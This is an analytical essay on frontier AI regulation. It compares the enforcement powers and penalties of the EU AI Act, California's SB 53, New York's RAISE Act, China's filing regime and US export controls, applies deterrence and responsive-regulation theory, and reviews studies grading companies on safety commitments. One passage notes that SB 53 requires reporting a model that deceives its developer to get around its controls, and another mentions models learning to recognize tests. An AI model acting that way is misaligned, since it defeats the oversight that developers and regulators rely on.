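*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

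Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company comply with its general duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. If a company volunteers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case.

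The European Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request. Its *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, and Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, denying access for an evaluation, and refusing a requested measure. (Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, but Article 101 contains none.) Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

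The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the offence is breaking the Act, so a signatory that misses one of the code's deadlines has not necessarily committed an offence, and a company can be fined even if it never signed the code.

The AI Office plans to begin with technical compliance dialogues rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice," with formal powers reserved for cases in which talks are not enough. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

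It may have too few staff for the task. The chairs of the safety chapter recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. In May 2026 Christoph still described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

Under the code, the invented company could not easily change its biology threshold overnight. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, although the text is unclear about whether this deadline covers amendments. If it changes the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the new version, unredacted, within five business days. The company's legal duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act and doesn't depend on the threshold it chose. The AI Office could decide that "three times" was too lenient,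 test the model and request that the company add the missing filter.

### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those above the statute's computing and revenue thresholds, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If such a developer's framework promises a filter and the developer releases the model without one, the attorney general can sue over the missing filter. The state doesn't have to show that the developer was likely to mislead anyone, as it would in a deception case.

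The company still decides how much to promise. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The statute sets no minimum standard for most of them. If the invented company had originally set its threshold at ten times the performance of novices with a search engine, it would have had to publish that number and comply with it, but the law would not have required a lower threshold.

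SB 53 also does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get approval or give advance notice, and no provision forbids a change that lowers protection. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

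The 30-day period leaves unclear whether the invented company could rely on its overnight change before publishing it. Suppose the company adopts the new threshold on Monday evening, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the revised framework three weeks later. Its lawyers could say that it complied with the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general could reply that the company had to follow the framework the public could read that day, in which it still promised the filter. A cautious company would publish the revised framework before releasing the model.

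Two other provisions make it harder to change a threshold quietly. Before or at the time of each release, a large developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The invented company would have to disclose a summary of the test result that led it to change the threshold, and it could not give a false reason for the change. If it said openly that the filter would cost too much, it would probably be within the law.

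### What California's officials learn, and from whom

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer may have to report a theft to the EU within five days without ever having to report it to California. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

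Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This matters because a company may use its most capable model for months before selling it. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports under California's public records law, but the office must publish anonymized, aggregate information about incidents each year, starting January 1, 2027.

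SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a model, so employees may be their best source of information. The law protects "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates.

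SB 53 itself doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients of protected whistleblower disclosures. A software engineer with no safety responsibilities is not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law may still apply.

### The penalties in SB 53

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* has no rule for counting violations. If a company releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it online for 100 days, a court might find one violation or many. The invented company saves $30 million by skipping its month of delay, so a court would have to find 30 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain.

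The statute's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also publish a basic report on it and disclose incidents, but this section sets no fine for failing to do so. The statute also gives the attorney general no specific power to stop a release or order a company to restore an old threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to changes, and on March 27, 2026 she signed amendments that removed the ban and aligned the act with SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

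The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At the new maximums, the invented company's penalties would exceed its $30 million saving only at the eleventh violation, when they would total $31 million.

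New York goes further than California in a few respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, and it requires large developers to register with the state by January 1 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law.

The more important difference may be who can add to the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over what a framework contains. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports Hochul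 as saying that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch." If the department required such safeguards, and courts found that the act allowed it to, part of the act would move from the publish-and-follow grade to the state-approval grade.

The enforcement institutions are new. The office in charge made its first full-time hire in September 2026. New York's attorney general, who can seek penalties in court, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

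### Filing and security assessment in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment before launch and file its algorithm with the authorities. Almost any general chatbot can influence opinion, so these requirements cover the main consumer products.

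Chinese law calls the process "filing," but it resembles licensing. A company tests its own service and sends the results and supporting documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves and ask for corrections before they accept the filing. After launch, authorities can demand explanations of training data and algorithms, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a serious problem.

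The tests deal mostly with the content of a model's answers. A Chinese standards committee issued the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service in February 2024, and a national standard later replaced it. The document calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The document lists 31 risks, including threats to socialist values, discrimination and violations of privacy. It also directs providers to pay attention to weapons, malware and models that deceive people or copy themselves, but its pass marks don't measure those dangers.

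The measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer therefore needs the state's acceptance to launch a chatbot, but the filing rules don't require it to test a model for dangerous capabilities before internal use.

### Federal powers and proposals in the United States

The US government can use export controls to block access to an AI model without needing an AI safety statute. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes it to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and the Commerce Department can require a license for controlled technology. Releasing that technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. A willful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can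 reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

The government's export-control directive of June 12, 2026 shows that officials believe these powers cover frontier models. They are poorly targeted at safety, though, because they regulate who may receive a technology and where, and don't set a standard for testing. An American company can normally use its own model at home with American staff. But a company that can't reliably separate foreign users and employees from American ones might have to withdraw a model from everyone. Courts are also less able to review export-control decisions than most federal regulation, because Congress exempted those decisions from much of the usual administrative procedure.

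An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework under which the government can examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House completed the framework on time but declined to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The framework is supposed to set rules for confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and to identify "trusted partners" that will also receive early access. Under the order, the threshold for covering a model and the process for testing its cyber capabilities are classified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, so they know much more about the framework than the public does.

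On its face, this framework is a pledge to government. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a company that refuses access breaks no known rule. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework and the use of export controls together amount to a licensing system in practice. A company deciding whether to volunteer its model would have to consider that the government can restrict the model by other means.

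Congress could replace these improvised arrangements with a statute. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

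### Where legal form and enforcement strength disagree

The table applies the six questions to the instruments in force or awaiting their start date.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | Who checks | Who can punish | Size of penalty | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts; each company writes its own framework | The AI Office proposes updates, and companies choose whether to sign them | The AI Office | Nobody, under the code itself | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Not under the code itself |
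| EU AI Act | EU legislators | EU legislators; the Commission can adjust thresholds | The AI Office, with access to models and source code | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, by having the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| SB 53 | The legislature writes the duty, the company most of the content | The legislature for the duty, the company for the content | State officials, from company and employee reports | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
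| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The legislature writes the duty, the company most of the content | The legislature, state rule-makers and, for its framework, the company | A new state office | The attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No |
| China's filing regime | The state | The state | The internet regulator | The internet regulator and other agencies | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | Yes, before a public launch |
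| US export controls | Congress and the Commerce Department | Congress and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce and Justice Departments | Fines, and prison for willful violations | Yes, for foreign access |
| US testing framework | The administration, after comments from companies | The administration | Government testers | Nobody, under the framework as far as is public | None known | No, as far as is public |

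The EU code and SB 53 are the clearest case where ranking by legal form differs from ranking by penalties and enforcement powers. The code ranks lower by legal form because a company may decline to sign it or withdraw, while SB 53 binds every large developer it covers. But for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the law behind the code allows a fine of up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The AI Office can also examine the model and question the company's threshold, whereas California's attorney general can mainly hold the company to the threshold it chose.

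China's filing regime is in the top grade for state involvement, but its published pass marks require little on the dangers classed as catastrophic under SB 53. A chatbot could meet every pass mark without anyone measuring how much it helps a novice grow a virus. A developer that signed the EU code would have to assess that risk and explain its conclusion to a regulator.

The US testing framework is a pledge by its terms, but the government that requests access also controls exports. If a company expects officials to use that power after a refusal, it may have more to lose by declining the pledge than by violating SB 53. Readers can't judge from the published texts how likely officials are to do so, because the framework is secret and the order contains no such threat.

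## What theories of regulation predict at each level

The legal texts set out what officials may do to a developer that breaks a rule, but the developer may still gain by breaking it. Whether it does depends on how likely officials are to catch it, what else it would lose, and whether stricter rules might follow. Economists and legal scholars have developed theories to predict how companies respond to these pressures, mostly by studying polluters, food producers and factories. These theories sometimes disagree about which level of state involvement would constrain a company most.

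### When a penalty deters

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and resources. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, applied the same reasoning to firms. A factory that must install a filter will do so only if the filter costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection.

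A frontier developer can also lose customers, staff and investors, so it complies with a rule if

q(F + R) ≥ B

where q is the chance that officials catch and punish the company, F is the penalty, R is its other losses if that happens, and B is what it gains by breaking the rule. This version assumes that the company is neutral about risk: a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million matters as much to it as a certain loss of $10 million.

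Suppose a company gains $50 million by breaking a rule. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, can't deter it even if officials are certain to catch it, unless being caught also costs it at least $49 million in other ways. If officials catch only half of all breaches, those other losses must reach $99 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $30 billion is 3% of turnover, or $900 million. Facing that fine, the company should comply once the chance of being caught passes about 5.6% (50 ÷ 900), even if it would lose nothing else. But regulators rarely start at the maximum, and if the company expected a tenth of it, the chance of being caught would have to reach about 56%.

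R is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. A $1 million fine might matter mostly because customers would learn of the breach from the court case. Employees or journalists can also expose a company when no official is involved, so a purely private policy can have some force under this condition.

Fines do less to make a company follow its own safety framework, because the company can usually change a rule instead of breaking it. Suppose keeping a threshold costs $50 million and changing it costs $5 million in bad publicity. The company will change it, and raising the fine for a breach from $1 million to $1 billion makes no difference. A large fine is much more useful when it backs a duty that the company can't rewrite, such as the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

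### Why large fines are not enough

In Becker's model, a government can deter violations with far fewer inspectors if it raises the fine enough. To a risk-neutral company, a 1% chance of a $5 billion fine is as bad as a 50% chance of a $100 million fine. But Heyes gives several reasons why this may not work. Statutes often cap fines, severe penalties that officials hardly ever use can look capricious, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The last limit matters for catastrophic risk because a disaster could cost far more than the developer is worth, and threatening a fine larger than the developer's worth adds no deterrence. Some American corporations have reduced their exposure further by moving their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

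In Becker's model, offenders who like taking risks respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its size, while cautious offenders respond more to its size. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty matters more. A large listed company might be cautious, and a developer that believes it must win a race to survive might take risks, so the same fine could deter the first and not the second.

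A penalty also has to grow with the offence. Once a firm has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how much each further step adds to the expected penalty. Suppose a developer promises ten tests in its framework, and a court would treat any number of missing tests as one violation with a flat fine. Once the developer has skipped one test, it has no legal reason to run the other nine.

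Companies can also respond to enforcement by making violations harder to detect or punish. In Heyes's model, a factory can add clean but useless sections so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty one. More frequent inspections then encourage concealment, while more thorough ones encourage the factory to choose equipment that is easier to inspect. In another model he describes, firms can hire lawyers to reduce their fines, and a stricter standard can lead them to spend more on lawyers and less on cutting pollution. A frontier developer might respond similarly, for example by keeping less detailed records of failed tests.

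Self-reporting saves regulators some of this work, because they don't have to detect what companies admit. But a company has little reason to confess unless staying silent is riskier. If officials discover one concealed incident in ten, the penalty for concealing it must be at least ten times the penalty for reporting it. That ratio is hard to achieve under incident-reporting laws with low maximum fines, although employees who can report safely raise the chance of discovery.

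### How the threat of regulation supports voluntary action

A company may accept a costly pledge, even one with no penalty attached, if refusing makes a law more likely. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled this bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In the simplest form of their model, a company accepts voluntary costs up to p times the cost of mandatory rules, where p, the regulatory threat, is the probability that the government will impose those rules if there is no agreement.

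If mandatory rules would cost a company $200 million, a 30% chance of those rules justifies up to $60 million of voluntary spending, and a 5% chance justifies up to $10 million. A company that bargains well may spend less. The first safeguards are often the cheapest, so $60 million may buy more than 30% of the protection that a law would require. If costs rose with the square of the level of protection, it would buy about 55%.

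A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a single company and a regulator could always reach an agreement that benefited both. A greater threat of legislation generally produced more pollution control, and a large enough threat could produce the ideal amount. Agreement was less likely with several companies, because each could hope that the others would do enough to prevent legislation. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which should make it easier for them to notice when one isn't contributing but also makes each holdout more important.

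A company's own policy can weaken the threat of legislation. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that acts first and a regulator that then offers an agreement and can seek legislation if talks fail. The more the company has already done, the less the regulator stands to gain from a law, so it puts less effort into getting one passed.

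Suppose the company in the example first spends $20 million on its own policy, which lowers the threat from 30% to 10%. If it then refuses an agreement, it has a 10% chance of paying $200 million and a 90% chance of paying only the $20 million it has already chosen to spend. The most it will accept in an agreement therefore falls from $60 million to $38 million (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20). The policy makes the company look responsible but may leave the public with less protection.

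This result depends on the government's options. Fleckinger and Glachant found that early self-regulation lowered social welfare when a voluntary agreement followed, but raised it when the government could only legislate. In a variant where the regulator could influence how strict the law was but not whether it passed, self-regulation had no effect on welfare. A company that publishes a safety framework before a bill can therefore sometimes, but not always, avoid regulation by committing to less than a law would require.

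Frontier AI differs from the model in two ways. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that a company keeps its agreement, whereas a frontier developer can abandon a pledge when the threat of regulation recedes. They also assume that the regulator offers not to add further rules in return. The White House can't promise that on behalf of Congress or California, so a company that signs a pledge may be regulated anyway, which makes the pledge worth less to it.

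Political scientists call the same pressure the "shadow of hierarchy." Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, tested the idea on voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries and concluded that the threat of legislation helped bring them about. Two industries are too few to show how often this happens. Threats can also backfire, as a sudden and apparently credible threat of legislation did in European intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and water. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of theory and evidence, noted that some scholars still consider voluntary approaches most likely to work when backed by a strong threat.

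### Responsive regulation and enforced self-regulation

Regulators have long disagreed about whether companies respond better to persuasion or to punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive regulation*, proposed using both in sequence, which they drew as a pyramid with the mildest and most common response at the bottom. A regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. When the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

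The regulator should seldom need the sanctions at the top of the pyramid, but companies have to believe that it would use them. It also needs intermediate steps, because few officials will shut down a large company over a late report. Finally, it has to deal with a company often enough to learn whether persuasion is working. Catastrophic risk makes this last condition harder to meet, because a regulator that begins gently may not get the chance to try something stronger.

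Of the instruments that apply to frontier developers, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a full pyramid, with several steps between informal talks and fines. SB 53 has fewer steps and a much lower maximum penalty. US export controls include severe measures but few mild ones suited to a safety problem.

A regulator with few powers of its own may be able to use the powers of others. John Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* page describes a "pyramid of networked escalation," in which a weak regulator increases pressure by enlisting more partners. For example, a state AI office with one full-time employee might first involve the attorney general, then other states, and then a developer's insurers and large customers.

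Ayres and Braithwaite also developed the idea of enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules suited to its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff monitor whether the rules are followed, while the regulator checks that the staff do this and can punish the company for breaking its own rules. This uses the company's expertise but stops it from deciding alone how much safety is enough.

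SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own safety rules but does not require the state to approve those rules. The EU code is closer to enforced self-regulation because the AI Office can at least dispute a signatory's reasoning. Enforced self-regulation requires officials who can recognize a weak rule, compliance staff who can resist their managers, and a limit on how easily the company can change the rule after approval.

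### Management-based regulation

A government can regulate what a company plans, what it does, or what results it achieves. Technology-based rules require particular equipment or methods, and performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines a third approach, in which the government requires companies to plan how they will meet a public goal but leaves the details to them.

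One case study is food safety, where a company has to identify where contamination could enter its process, decide how to control it at those points, and keep records of whether the controls worked. Inspectors can check the plan and the records even though they can't test every meal. This approach suits problems where companies differ too much for one method to fit them all and officials can't easily measure the result.

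Frontier AI has a version of both problems, because the best way to test or secure a model keeps changing, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful rather than lucky. Requiring developers to publish and follow a safety framework therefore makes sense in theory. But Coglianese and Lazer also concluded that management-based regulation entangles government and business more than most regulation does. Regulators have to intervene at several stages of production, and it is often unclear what "good management" means.

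If officials can't tell good plans from bad ones, a company can meet its duty with a polished document and little else. The approach also works better when the company already has its own reason to prevent the harm. A food company that poisons its customers loses them, but most victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have been the developer's customers. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection.

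### The case against more state involvement

Companies usually know far more about their products than regulators do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also point to government's lack of technical expertise. An official who writes a detailed rule with such limited knowledge may require useless work or forbid a better safeguard.

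Developers' greater knowledge is also a reason to check on them. According to Heyes, the US General Accounting Office estimated in 1979 that only 3% of the pollution sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Officials listed sources as compliant by default unless they had shown them to be in violation. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They recommend that governments begin by mandating broad principles, have regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and urgently build expertise. The knowledge gap is therefore a stronger objection to detailed state standards than to inspections, which help close it.

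Specific rules also become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that such rules give companies more certainty and are easier and less expensive to enforce, while principles adapt better. They expect regulation to become more rule-based as knowledge improves. Until then, a rule that prescribes a particular test could require developers to keep running it long after models have learned to recognize it.

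Technical rules can become outdated quickly, as thresholds based on computing power show. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performed better when given more computing power to work through a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It is also unclear which computation should count toward such a threshold. A company might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run, and it has a reason to prefer whichever counting method keeps it below the threshold.

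Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies according to, for example, their total annual spending on AI research and development. Companies would find it harder to avoid such a rule by redesigning a single model. SB 53 only partly takes this approach, because it combines a revenue test with a computing threshold.

Another objection is that industries capture their regulators. Officials may depend on companies for information and future jobs, and established companies may welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. This problem probably grows with state involvement, because companies have more reason to lobby over a licence to release a model than over a duty to publish a document. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a place in its negotiations, and the right to sue when it fails to act.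 That helps only if the groups can understand the information, and developers would resist sharing their secrets with them. Self-regulation doesn't remove industry influence either, since companies then write their own rules.

Officials who can block a model for safety reasons could also misuse that power to punish a critic, help a favored company or demand politically convenient answers. Legislatures can reduce this risk by requiring published standards, written reasons and court review. But these protections take time, and a regulator facing an imminent danger may need to act within days. Refusing to pass a safety law doesn't avoid the problem if officials can hastily adapt powers designed for other purposes, such as export controls, which courts have less scope to review.

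In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets as a way around several of these objections. A government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators could pay enough to hire experts and would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would revoke the licences of those that failed.

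Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies, paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, gave high grades to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Clark and Hadfield's proposal prevents such leniency only if the government can measure results and is willing to revoke licences. Results are especially hard to measure for rare catastrophes. The market would also be small, and a private regulator with four clients might struggle to discipline one that provided a quarter of its income.

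### What each level should produce

If penalties matter most, a government-backed code with large fines should constrain developers more than a statute with small ones. If the threat of regulation matters most, company policies and pledges should become stricter when binding rules look likely and weaker when they don't. Management-based regulation should improve planning and records first, and its effect on model safety is less certain. The table lists the predictions that follow from these theories.

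| Level | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Companies keep cheap promises and rewrite expensive ones, especially when a rival is close. | A company gives up a valuable launch or contract to keep a promise, with little publicity and no law in prospect. |
| Pledge to government | Companies do more while binding rules look likely and less when the threat fades. They keep promises that outsiders can check more often than vague ones. | Companies keep making costly efforts after the threat has gone. |
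| Government-backed code | Companies change costly practices once the regulator can inspect them and impose large fines, and most disputes end before a fine. | Conduct stays the same after enforcement powers begin, or companies treat fines as a routine expense. |
| Duty to publish and follow | Nearly all companies publish the required documents. When a promise becomes expensive, they amend or soften it before they openly break it. | Companies keep strict thresholds that they could lawfully relax, at a cost they would not otherwise have accepted. |
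| State approval | Companies delay or change releases, mainly to satisfy whatever officials test. Lobbying and accusations of political bias increase. | Officials approve nearly everything without changes, or companies release models despite a refusal. |

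## Studies that score companies against their commitments

Several research groups have graded AI developers on how well they keep their safety commitments. Most of this work covers company policies and pledges to governments, because the texts and some of the evidence of compliance are public. Under the newer laws, companies send much of the required information to regulators in confidence, so outsiders have less to grade at the higher levels of state involvement.

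### Sixteen companies and the White House pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from their wording and gives each company one point or zero on each indicator. It counts only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and journalism did not affect the scores.

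One indicator comes from a sentence in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams." To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and document that the team had adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Two of the researchers scored each company separately, with a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole group settled disagreements. Across all indicators, the two agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%). Only Google and Inflection earned this point. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their launch preparations and authorized their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. OpenAI, which had the highest total, did not earn it. Its team may have had plenty of authority, but the researchers found no public document showing it.

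The published paper gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the preprint gives 52%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

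Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the paper also reports that 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.) The companies' promise to protect their weights didn't require them to publish how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but noted that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair criticism of the companies' transparency, but it doesn't establish that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, and some of the 11 largely don't develop models.

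Companies therefore failed an indicator if they disclosed nothing about it, but passed if it did not apply to them. Those whose models don't generate audio or images automatically passed most of the indicators on labeling AI-generated content, which helped lift the average for that commitment to 92.2%. The average was 83.9% among the eight companies whose models do. Commitments with more indicators also implicitly count for more in the overall score. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and the security of model weights has three, so a company could score zero on security and still reach 90% overall.

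Where promises were vague, Wang and colleagues had to decide how much a company had to do to earn a point. They credited constructive steps even if the company also did things that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They were stricter about bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Salesforce considered its bounty program to meet the pledge, but it got no point because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excluded many problems with models arguably complied.

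Companies have also disputed what the pledge required. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing information beyond what was disclosed publicly. Meta also told Transformer that it didn't test specifically for self-replication, which the pledge mentions, but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor.

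The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the pledge fitted the first group's existing business better. That seems likely, because the first group included most of the leading American developers, which had large safety programs to write about. Its one weak performer, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

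None of these figures measures the effect of signing. The study didn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, and its searches covered actions from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the pledge, so a company could earn points for things it had already done. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges require progress reports, partly to show whether companies did anything they would not have done without the pledge.

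### Which companies published the frameworks they promised in Seoul

One promise in the Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to score because it only requires checking whether a company has published a safety framework. Ten of the 16 original signatories had published one by December 2025. METR's count of 12 developers also includes Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that signed later.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published a summary of its existing governance practices but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

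At least one of the ten, xAI, was late. It published a draft in February 2025, when the promise fell due, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed six months later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of a watchdog group, the Midas Project. The group had rated every signatory soon after the deadline and concluded that companies fell short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

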